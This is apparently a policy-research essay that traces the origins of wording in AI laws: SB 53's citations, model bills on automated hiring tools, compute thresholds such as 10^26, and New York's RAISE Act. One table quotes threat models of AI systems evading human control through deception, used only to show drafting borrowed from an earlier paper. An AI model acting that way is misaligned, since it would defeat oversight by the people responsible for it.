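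In their report, Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislative finding repeats this sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations. In July, the Assembly committee had cited the report in proposing annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The omission suggests that someone edited the quotation to match the bill.

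The whistleblower provisions show why dates matter even when a citation is explicit. The supporters' letter quotes the report's advice to protect employees who disclose risks that may not violate any law, and describes it as "mirrored in SB 53". The two do match, but the 5 March version of the bill already protected employees who reported a "critical risk", almost two weeks before the draft report came out. The report cannot have been the source of that protection, though it may have helped to defend it or shaped later changes.

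A citation can even accompany a provision that the cited work argues against. The committee's staff described a set of amendments as incorporating further recommendations from the report, and one of them limited the law to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue ($500 million in the enacted law). Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a revenue-based exemption could suit a law meant to protect startups, but in their conclusions they called generic thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape", because small companies can build influential and risky models. A reader who saw only the committee's summary would overestimate the report's support for the threshold.

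The bill's supporters had an obvious reason to cite this report, because SB 53 needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned it. Encode AI (2025), another co-sponsor, wrote in the headline of its announcement that the July amendments "would codify recommendations" from the working group. At a September hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Adam Billen, who supported the bill, said that the final changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, and that they would "more closely align with the working group's recommendations". If both are true, the report could have mattered less as a source of ideas than as terms that the governor and the bill's supporters could both accept.

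Some of those ideas had originally come from Wiener's side. MultiState noted that the draft report's principles closely resembled the final version of SB 1047, and Bommasani and colleagues discussed that bill in their report. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols and publish redacted versions. The report recommended more transparency about safety practices, and SB 53 then required developers to publish their protocols. A researcher who traced that requirement only as far as the citation in SB 53 would credit the report with an idea that Wiener had put in a bill the year before.

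## Model bills in US state AI legislation

The safety-protocol requirement in SB 53 was fairly easy to follow back, because the same senator had put it in an earlier bill. State bills on automated decisions are harder to trace. From 2023, legislators in many states proposed rules for software that helps to decide who gets a job or a loan, and at least three organizations wrote templates for AI laws:

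- Workday's template relies on impact assessments that companies can carry out themselves. According to The Record, it requires no independent audits and gives workers no right to sue.
- The Lawyers' Committee's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) would ban discrimination by algorithms, require an independent audit where harm is plausible, and let individuals sue.
- ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would create a state AI office that could grant companies temporary relief from regulations while it studied their products.

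Pham and colleagues compared all three templates with 1,804 state and federal bills, which makes their January 2026 study the most complete tracing of AI legislation so far. The table shows how many bills had close matches (80% or more) for at least ten of a template's sentences.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington State 1 |
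| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington State 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample. But most of the sample is about task forces, deepfakes, schools and other subjects that the Workday and Lawyers' Committee templates hardly cover. The study's group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems has only 319 bills. If all 21 matches with those two templates are in that group, they make up about 7% of it.

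The totals don't show which organization was most successful. Pham and colleagues chose a cutoff of ten sentences partly to be strict with the Lawyers' Committee bill, which is longer, but a longer template still has more sentences that can match. The ALEC row covers only one of that group's templates. ALEC (2026) now also offers a Right to Compute Act and bills on AI taxes and on deepfakes of child sexual abuse, none of which the study tested.

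Workday matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed. The 2025 data cover only part of the year, but that is a weaker explanation because Lawyers' Committee matches rose over the same months. Some drafters may also have changed the disputed wording. In April 2024, Scherer (2024) asked lawmakers to eliminate the "controlling factor" requirement, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2025) uses the phrase "substantial factor". But with counts this small, two or three bills could account for most of the drop.

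### Why the two investigations disagree

The Record listed California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington State. Pham and colleagues confirmed all of these except Connecticut and added Oklahoma's HB 3835.

Connecticut's SB 2 contained the template's most important line but few of its other sentences. The text filed on 21 February 2024 (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) defines an automated decision tool as one that someone has specifically developed, marketed or modified "to make, or be a controlling factor in making, any consequential decision", which is nearly the same line as in the other states. But the bill runs to 37 pages, also covers generative AI, and has its own wording for most of the duties it places on companies.

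The line's legal effect grew as the bill changed. In February it helped to define "algorithmic discrimination", while most of the duties applied to a broader class of "high-risk" systems. That class included any system that in practice made a consequential decision or was a controlling factor in one, whatever its maker had designed it for. In the 58-page version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), drafters moved the narrower line into the definition of a high-risk system, so it limited those duties too. They also changed "specifically modified" to "intentionally and substantially modified", so a text-reuse program would have scored the line as less similar to the template even though its legal effect had grown.

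"Controlling factor" was still central to the bill after the Senate's changes of 17 April, according to *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), an article by CBIA, a Connecticut business association. A final amendment may have removed the phrase, which could help explain the low count because the study used only the latest version of each bill. But the bill could have missed the ten-sentence cut-off even with the phrase.

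A bill could copy only the template's definition of which tools the law covers, and so contain the loophole that critics objected to, yet not count under the study's rule. Another bill could copy ten sentences about record-keeping, trade secrets and the contents of an impact assessment, and would count even though it covers every tool that plays any part in a decision and so lacks the loophole.

The New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), bill S5641-A, has another decisive sentence. Under it, a company that complied with the bill would automatically count as complying with any local law on audits of hiring tools. The sentence could have released employers from the independent audits that New York City's law requires, but a sentence count gives it the same weight as any other.

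*Understanding AI Legislation* (2025), an earlier study from Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, compared bills with templates by content instead of wording. Scorers answered yes-or-no questions about 23 bills, such as whether a bill requires impact assessments. The researchers then divided the number of questions answered "yes" for both a bill and a template by the number answered "yes" for either. This method can detect a reworded requirement, but it counts every question equally. The few clauses of any template that people fought over are worth listing and reporting separately from the total.

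The disagreement over Oklahoma is easier to explain. The Record wrote of "at least" six states, so a program that read every bill could be expected to find another. Oklahoma is also on the list of "Workday Bills" by CWA (2026), the communications workers' union. Five states on that list had no bill with ten matching sentences: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia. The other four states' bills may, like Connecticut's, share a key line and little else, or CWA may have counted more loosely.

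Oklahoma's drafters may not have used the template. Their bill is called the Ethical Artificial Intelligence Act, and its official title also mentions algorithmic discrimination. Washington State's HB 1951 is for "promoting ethical artificial intelligence by protecting against algorithmic discrimination". The Center for Technological Responsibility dates the Washington text to 14 December 2023, so Oklahoma could have copied it. Checking this would require comparing the two bills, including any departures from the template that they share.

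### Which text came first

The Utah bill in the ALEC row is very probably the source of ALEC's model act. ALEC (2024) wrote that Utah's SB 149, signed in March 2024, "later inspired" the model act, which ALEC finalized that August. The bill as introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), was filed on 25 January.

In the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), one purpose of the program is to research the "risks, benefits, impacts, and policy implications" of AI. The clause in ALEC's version is identical except that it puts "benefits" before "risks". The two clauses have a fuzzy ratio of about 95%, so the study's method would count them as a match, but it would not show that ALEC was the one that copied.

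ALEC's template also omits the section of SB 149 that made companies liable for using AI in ways that break consumer protection law without proper disclosure, although ALEC praised the law's transparency requirements as reasonable.

Among the other three matches, a bill with "benefits, risks" probably follows ALEC, and one with "risks, benefits" probably follows Utah. If legislators in Indiana, North Carolina or Texas introduced their text before August 2024, they can't have taken it from the finished template. The template's long section on inventories of state agencies' AI systems needs a separate check, because a match there may be unrelated to the laboratory.

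The direction of reuse is also uncertain for the four Lawyers' Committee matches from 2023, because the Lawyers' Committee didn't publish its model until December of that year. Tech Policy Press' tracker entry *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) gives the date as December 15.

According to the committee's summary, its drafters took concepts from existing proposals, including the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, California's AB 331 and a bill in Washington, D.C. They also modified H.R. 8152, a federal privacy bill from 2022. Some of the four matches may therefore be bills the committee drew on.

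Other bills may be related to the model only through H.R. 8152. The study couldn't detect this link because its sample began in January 2023. Privacy bills share many definitions. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the committee's model closely, defines personal data partly as information "linked or reasonably linkable, alone or in combination with other information" to a person or device. The American Privacy Rights Act, also from 2024, uses the same eleven words to define covered data. A state privacy bill based on H.R. 8152 could reach ten matching sentences even if its drafter had never seen the committee's model.

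In March 2019, Free Press (2019) announced a model Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act that its advocacy arm had written with the Lawyers' Committee. A bill from early 2023 could therefore have borrowed the committee's language from this 2019 text instead.

For each of the four bills, the last version from before 15 December 2023 would show whether the finished model could be its source. For the later bills, it would help to count matches only with template sentences that do not already appear in H.R. 8152 or the other named proposals. For now, the direction of copying is well established for only one of the twelve, the AI Civil Rights Act.

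Text matching can also miss borrowing. The committee names California's AB 331 as one of its sources, but no California bill reached ten matching sentences, apparently because the committee borrowed more of AB 331's ideas than its wording.

AB 331 is also the main alternative to Workday's template as the possible source of the "controlling factor" clause. In a June 2023 policy paper, three months after the clause entered the bill, Workday (2023) called AB 331 "a promising benchmark for AI regulation" and praised it for targeting tools that are the controlling factor in a decision. This praise is consistent with Workday later copying the clause from California, but also with Workday having suggested it to California.

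Pham and colleagues wrote that they could not explain the three Workday matches from 2023, but the dates of the versions make the puzzle smaller. The study doesn't list the three bills, but its totals by state and year would fit these:

| Bill | Why it would count as 2023 | Earliest known date of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 331 | Introduced in January 2023 | 16 March 2023 |
| New York S5641 | Introduced on 10 March 2023 | 8 January 2024 |
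| Washington State HB 1951 | Text dated 14 December 2023 | 14 December 2023 |

The New York date comes from LegiScan's *NY S05641* (2023), which lists the amended version, S5641-A, under 8 January 2024. The Record gives the same day as the introduction date of New York's bill. Unless the original version from March already had the clause, the clause dates from 2024, despite the 2023 bill number. AB 331 would then be the only one of the three whose clause clearly predates the winter when the other states' bills appeared.

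New York's wording is also the closest to Workday's. The Record quotes Workday's text as saying a tool must be "the controlling factor", and the New York State Senate bill uses the same words. The bills in California, Washington State, Illinois and Connecticut say "a controlling factor" and also cover tools that make the decision outright. New York's bill defines its phrase as a factor "weighted more than all other factors combined", so it would not cover a hiring tool that counted for exactly half of a decision. A one-word difference is weak evidence, but it suggests that New York's drafters worked from Workday's text, while drafters in the other states may have worked from California's.

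### How the clause could have traveled

Interviews and public statements show some of the possible routes:

| State | What people have said | Most plausible route for the clause |
|---|---|---|
| California | The press release for AB 2930 quoted Workday saying it had contributed to the bill | The earlier AB 331; who wrote the clause there is unknown |
| Connecticut | The sponsor, James Maroney, received Workday's model and considered its ideas | The template, or another state's bill |
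| Washington State | The sponsor, Clyde Shavers, worked with Workday and other technology companies, and spoke to a California legislator | California's bill, the companies, or both |
| Illinois and Rhode Island | Workday says it did not lobby on AI governance there | Another state's bill |
| New York | The sponsor did not respond to The Record | The template |

In the study, Illinois had three of the nine Workday matches, more than any other state, and Rhode Island had one. If the denial about these two states is accurate, four of the nine matches come from states where the company had not lobbied on the subject, at least up to March 2024. Lobbying can also fail to produce a match. Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse testified to Maryland lawmakers in October 2023, but nobody had introduced a bill there by the time of The Record's article.

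Shavers' account makes it hard to tell whether his source was Workday or California's legislators. His bill's definition is identical to the one in California's AB 331, so he could have copied it from there without seeing Workday's draft. But Workday was also encouraging states to copy each other. Morse told the Maryland lawmakers that settling on a common model was "going to be key", and urged legislators elsewhere to follow Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor in California. Workday may therefore have helped to spread a clause that it didn't write. That would still count as influence if the other states' bills would have been worded differently without its efforts.

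The clause may also have spread through Maroney's multi-state working group. The Record reports that many states copied Connecticut's data privacy law, partly because of the same group. However, the Workday executive presented to the group on 1 March 2024, after legislators had introduced all six bills, so that presentation can't be how the clause first reached them, though earlier meetings or shared drafts could have been.

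A list of the group's members and meetings would show which sponsors could have exchanged text. Small differences in wording would also help trace the source. Connecticut's bill has "any consequential decision" where California's has "consequential decisions", so if Connecticut's version appeared in another member's bill, Connecticut would be the likely source.

The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, may have been another channel. It hosts slides in which Workday proposed separate responsibilities for the developers of AI tools and the businesses that use them. Presentations like this can spread the structure of a law even when no text is copied.

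### How rare copying is

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper, compared more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025 with each other rather than with templates. Repetition within a state was common, but copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions. Starting from three templates can therefore give the false impression that most AI bills descend from one.

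The paper probably grew out of a doctoral dissertation of August 2025 with a matching dataset. There, Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, described four patterns:

- Legislators reintroduce a bill in their own state in a later session.
- Legislators in one state file near-duplicates in the same session, which Kim regards as largely symbolic.
- Bills in different states converge on similar rhetoric.
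- A few bills reuse text from another state's earlier session.

When people talk about model legislation, they usually mean only the last kind of spread, which Kim called limited.

The study's table may count the same proposal more than once within a state. California's two Workday matches are probably AB 331 and AB 2930, and AB 2930 was largely a new attempt at AB 331. Illinois' three may also include repeats. The nine bills come from six states, and the number of states is the safer measure of how far the wording spread, though even those six may not have adopted it independently.

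Copying is more open in some other policy documents. Memon and colleagues show that school guidance in both West Virginia and Utah contains passages from TeachAI's template. Education departments may copy more openly because they have less need than legislators to present the text as their own.

Of the 23 bills that Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility scored, 83% had wording highly similar to established definitions of AI, which is consistent with the finding about definitions. For example, New York's S5641-A takes its definition of artificial intelligence almost word for word from a 2020 federal law. Bills from two states that use that definition will match each other even if the states' legislators have never been in contact and no advocate was involved.

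But how much effect a law has can depend on definitions like the one with the "controlling factor" clause. So even if copying is rare and mostly limited to definitions, it could still determine which companies a law covers.

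## "Frontier model" and the compute threshold in research papers and statutes

Laws on the most advanced AI models also depend on a short definition. California's SB 53 applies to a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Both the number and most of the words around it are older than the bill. The phrase "frontier model", the clause on counting operations and the number are easier to trace separately, because many texts contain only one or two of them.

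### What "frontier" meant in 2023

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published an influential early definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper uses "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks ...". This definition depends on what a model might be able to do, regardless of the resources used to develop it.

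Two other texts from the same month tied the word to the state of the industry. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The Frontier Model Forum, founded by four of those companies, described frontier models as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. That definition would be awkward in a statute because, taken literally, a model would stop being a frontier model as soon as a rival matched it.

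President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, printed as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), used another term, "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples, and they closely resemble three of the four that Anderljung and colleagues had given:

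| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Producing and spreading highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | No counterpart |
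| "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The sequence of the list and the odd phrase "through means of" make it likely that the order's drafters borrowed from the paper, either directly or through a memo or draft that used its language. The topics alone would prove little, because weapons, hacking and deception were already standard examples in AI safety research. A search for "frontier AI" would miss the similarity, because the drafters used a different term.

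Two bills by California Senator Scott Wiener then switched the test from capabilities to compute. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used "frontier" in its title but called its target a "covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, summarizes this as mainly a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which was enacted, puts "frontier model" and the 10^26 threshold in the same definition.

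| Date | Text | Term | What qualifies a model | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Frontier AI model | It "could possess dangerous capabilities" | 10^26, as an example in an appendix |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | No fixed term | More overall power than "the current industry frontier" | None |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Frontier model | Capabilities beyond those of the most advanced existing models | None |
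| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Dual-use foundation model | "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" | 10^26, as a temporary trigger for reports |
| June 2024 version | SB 1047 | Covered model | Compute above the figure, at a cost of over $100 million | 10^26 |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Frontier model | A "foundation model" with compute above the figure | 10^26 |

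### One clause in an order and two bills

The number was not part of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions under which companies had to report on their models, and supplied a compute threshold to use until then. The two California bills turned this stopgap into a definition, with almost no change to the wording:

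| Part of the clause | Order | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "any model that was" | "An artificial intelligence model" | "a foundation model that was" |
| Verb | "trained using" | Same | Same |
| Quantity | "a quantity of computing power" | Same | Same |
| Comparison | "greater than" | Same | Same |
| Number | 10^26 | Same | Same |
| Unit | "integer or floating-point operations" | Same | Same |
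| What comes next | A lower figure, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The $100 million cost test | A rule that later training counts toward the total |

The shared passage, from "trained using" to "operations", is 14 words long and contains five different ten-word runs, the minimum that Wilkerson and colleagues' filter required. All five runs include the number, because it is the tenth word, and the Federal Register's online text puts the exponent between backslashes. A program will find no ten-word run that the order and the bills share unless it first converts such variants to one form.

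SB 1047 has a second match with the same part of the order, which makes it less likely that the fourteen shared words are a coincidence or come from an older text. Section 4.2(b) also covered large computing clusters, which it described as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100" gigabits per second, with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster repeats both phrases and both figures. It leaves out the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, so it would also have covered a cluster spread over several sites.

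The order's drafters may have adapted some of this wording themselves. The Commerce Department's export rules of October 2022 had defined a supercomputer partly by its "maximum theoretical compute capacity". SB 1047 uses "theoretical maximum", as the order does, so the order is the closer source. The order describes a cluster again in section 4.2(c), with "compute capacity" instead of "computing capacity". SB 1047 matches the first description, in section 4.2(b), so whoever wrote the bill probably worked from that section. Wiener introduced SB 1047 about three months after the order, and the timing and matching wording together make borrowing close to certain.

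The clause in SB 53 could have come from either text. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, about two weeks after Wiener introduced the bill, but its text was still easy to find. SB 1047 is the more likely source because SB 53 shares other wording with it. Both bills include provisions for keeping the definition up to date with "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". The order's provision for updating its threshold has none of this language. So the clause most plausibly passed from the order to SB 1047 and then to SB 53.

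### What the matching words don't show

The clause barely changed, but changes to the sentences around it affect which models the law covers. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves through feedback. SB 53 counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model. SB 1047 had a separate test for later training, which applied from 3 × 10^25 operations but only if the original model was already over 10^26, so the developer could have argued that the model fell outside the bill.

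SB 1047 also had a $100 million cost test. According to the committee analysis, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute figure starting in 2027, but only the Legislature could have changed the cost figure. As chips became cheaper, models of a given size would gradually have fallen below $100 million and out of the bill's scope. SB 53's definition of a model has no cost test, but most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

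California's reuse of the order's clause doesn't mean that the order caused the state to regulate. Wiener had filed SB 294, a short statement of intent on AI safety, in September 2023, almost seven weeks before the order came out. Three organizations sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Any of them might have suggested the federal wording, and the bill's text would look the same whether or not they did.

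In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom criticized the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which states the compute threshold in the same 14 words. The threshold alone can't have been unacceptable to him, though he may have minded it less in a bill with lighter duties.

### Who proposed 10^26?

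In May 2023, well before the order, OpenAI's leaders publicly wrote that an international authority should oversee AI projects above a threshold of capability "or resources like compute", without giving a figure.

The closest published precedent for the figure is in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues offered a compute threshold, with 10^26 operations as an example, as one simple way for a regulator to turn their definition into a workable rule. They liked that developers could tell before training whether a rule would cover them, but noted that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so models below a fixed threshold become more dangerous over time.

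The paper came out almost four months before the order, and their matching lists of dangerous capabilities suggest that the order's drafters knew the paper. But the paper measures compute in "FLOP", while the order uses "integer or floating-point operations". The order may include integer operations so that developers could not avoid the threshold by training models with integer arithmetic.

Another account gives more credit to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does a lot of work for the US government. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order and had advanced provisions including the reporting requirements for powerful models, where 10^26 appears. Bordelon presented this as part of a network of influence funded by technology billionaires. RAND also routinely gives agencies technical advice, so its involvement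 isn't surprising in itself. The report is good evidence that RAND had access to the relevant part of the order, but it doesn't show who chose the number.

Officials may also have arrived at the number without help. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who wanted a round number just above the training compute of every existing model would have picked 10^26. Only two or three powers of ten were plausible, so a shared threshold is much weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared unusual phrase.

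These accounts are compatible. RAND's staff could have read the paper and recommended its example, and officials could have accepted the number because it was round and covered nothing yet on the market. The paper is the best candidate for the source of the number, but the order cites nobody, and none of this evidence identifies who wrote the number into it.

Drafts and memos from the White House could answer the question. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't request the Biden administration's records until January 2030, and confidential advice to the president can stay closed for up to 12 years after he left office. Interviews with the drafters would be quicker. Even if a funder found that a grantee's paper was the first to print 10^26, it still wouldn't know whether the order would have had a different threshold without that paper.

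### The European Union's 10^25

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also uses a compute threshold, but with a different number. It defines a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as one with "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold itself. SB 53, by contrast, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that passes its compute threshold.

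The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 had rules for foundation models but no compute threshold. Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on one in December 2023. The US order came out between those dates and could have inspired the threshold, but so could the papers and company proposals that were circulating by then.

Article 3 of the Act defines a floating-point operation in the same 35 words as section 3 of the order, starting with "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The second half of the definition resembles the opening of Wikipedia's article on floating-point arithmetic at the time, so the order's drafters may have had a source of their own. But the Act also shares the first half with the order, so whoever drafted the Act's definition probably took it from the order.

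Searching only for the threshold clause would miss the link between the Act and the order, because the Act's clause refers to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", which shares almost nothing with the order's wording. Someone who found only the shared definition might wrongly conclude that the EU had copied the American rule. The Europeans apparently read the order and then chose a threshold ten times lower. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

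### The same phrase without the number

In June 2026, President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the phrase another legal meaning. It created the category "covered frontier model" without mentioning compute. The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the "threshold" at which a model belongs in the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

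A keyword search would probably pair this order with SB 53, since both contain "frontier model", "threshold" and "framework". All three terms mean different things in the two texts. SB 53's threshold for a frontier model is an amount of computing, while the order's threshold is a level of hacking ability. "Framework" refers to a document that a company writes about its own safety practices in SB 53, and to an arrangement between companies and the government in the order. The order's use of "covered" is also poor evidence of a link with SB 1047's "covered model", because the word is standard in legal drafting.

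The two definitions can produce quite different lists of models. The table applies them, and the EU's, to three hypothetical foundation models:

| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations, poor at hacking | Presumed to have high impact capabilities | Not a frontier model | Probably not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, poor at hacking | Presumed to have high impact capabilities | Frontier model | Probably not covered |
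| 8 × 10^24 operations, excellent at hacking | Not presumed, but the Commission could designate it | Not a frontier model | Covered if it exceeds the classified threshold |

The entries for the order have to be tentative. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and left the definition to agencies, with a deadline of 1 August. The White House finalized the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

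A capability test can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss, and it does not become outdated as algorithms improve. By testing capability, the 2026 order comes closer than SB 53 to the original meaning of "frontier AI" in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, although the order covers only one kind of danger. But a developer can't apply a secret test before training a model, and outsiders can't check the result afterward. Both problems are among the practical considerations that the California Report raised about thresholds and that SB 53 requires a state department to take into account.

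### Which definition the federal bills use

Members of Congress have mostly kept the compute threshold in their bills, but they have not always used the phrase "frontier model". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations but calls the models above it "advanced artificial intelligence systems". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve. Searching for the number would find this bill even if a search for "frontier model" missed it.

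The closest match with SB 53 is the 22 July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of a frontier model repeats California's compute clause in full. The next sentence, on counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is nearly identical. The main change is from California's "material modifications" to "substantial modification". The bill also has California's definition of a foundation model, with the same three conditions in the same order, and most of its definition of catastrophic risk.

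This much shared wording leaves little doubt about borrowing, but some of it may not have come directly from California's law. New York's law also uses California's wording. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill as part of a larger framework, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had compared a draft of that act with the state laws and found that the draft's key definitions, including the 10^26 figure, largely followed theirs. The wording therefore probably passed from the state laws to the draft, and from the draft to the FRONTIER Act.

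The July text also has traces of an earlier draft. Its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but other sections refer to them by letter. For example, the definition of a frontier model is number 12, but the bill calls it "subsection (l)", using the twelfth letter of the alphabet. Someone evidently converted a lettered list to a numbered one without updating the cross-references. The letters fit the order of definitions in the FRONTIER Act and not in SB 53, so they point to an earlier federal draft, even though California's statutes also letter their definitions.

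The July text also misprints the threshold as "10 × 26", which would set it at 260 operations and make every foundation model a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has the correct figure, but an exact search for "10^26" would not find the bill.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, yet those advances are the main argument for lowering a threshold, as Anderljung and colleagues had explained. SB 53 leaves changes to the Legislature, but the department that advises it can recommend raising or lowering the threshold. The duties also fall on different companies, which can happen even when two laws share a definition of the model. The FRONTIER Act's "large frontier developer" needs at least $1 billion in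 AI development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue.

By early December 2026, three newer texts were competing in Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them by regulator, testing and liability, but does not set out how each defines the models it covers. The revised FRONTIER Act may not have kept the July definition. Obernolte, who introduced the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, and bills are often redrafted when their sponsors change.

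The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline beforehand, on 19 November, titled *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A provision that Hashim and colleagues quote would let the government limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" of frontier models, or the "inputs" to their development, which could include compute. The quoted text doesn't establish whether capabilities or compute make a model a frontier model, so tracing the term requires comparing the definitions sections of the three bills directly.

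Congress's choice of definition could also affect California. The state's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, the first by 1 January 2027, and must align them with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress enacts the July wording, California would have little to change, because that wording largely repeats SB 53's own definition. If Congress chooses a capability test, the department would have to consider recommending that the statute keep the phrase "frontier model" but give it a new meaning.

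## How New York's AI safety law came to use California's wording

New York's AI safety law repeats SB 53's definition of a frontier model, along with most of the rest of SB 53. In June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53, both houses of New York's legislature had passed a quite different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after they agreed to replace most of its text with California's. Journalists documented the change while the two sides were still negotiating, so we know how the wording reached New York.

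### From the June bill to the March law

When Bores introduced the bill, his memo listed four things AI developers need to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), amendments removed the third-party review and the employee protection before the bill passed. Bores said his office thought existing labor law already protected most whistleblowers.

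New York's governors have an unusual power to secure changes to bills that have already passed. The governor signs the bill as it stands, and legislative leaders promise to introduce a second bill, called a "chapter amendment", that changes it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* notes that no law obliges the legislature to follow through, but that it has never reneged. Hochul has done this with roughly one bill in seven.

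In the second week of December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the legislature a redline of the RAISE Act. Two people who had reviewed it told Lapowsky that it struck out the entire act and inserted the language of California's SB 53 with minimal changes (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into...*). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* also described the new text as nearly verbatim from SB 53.

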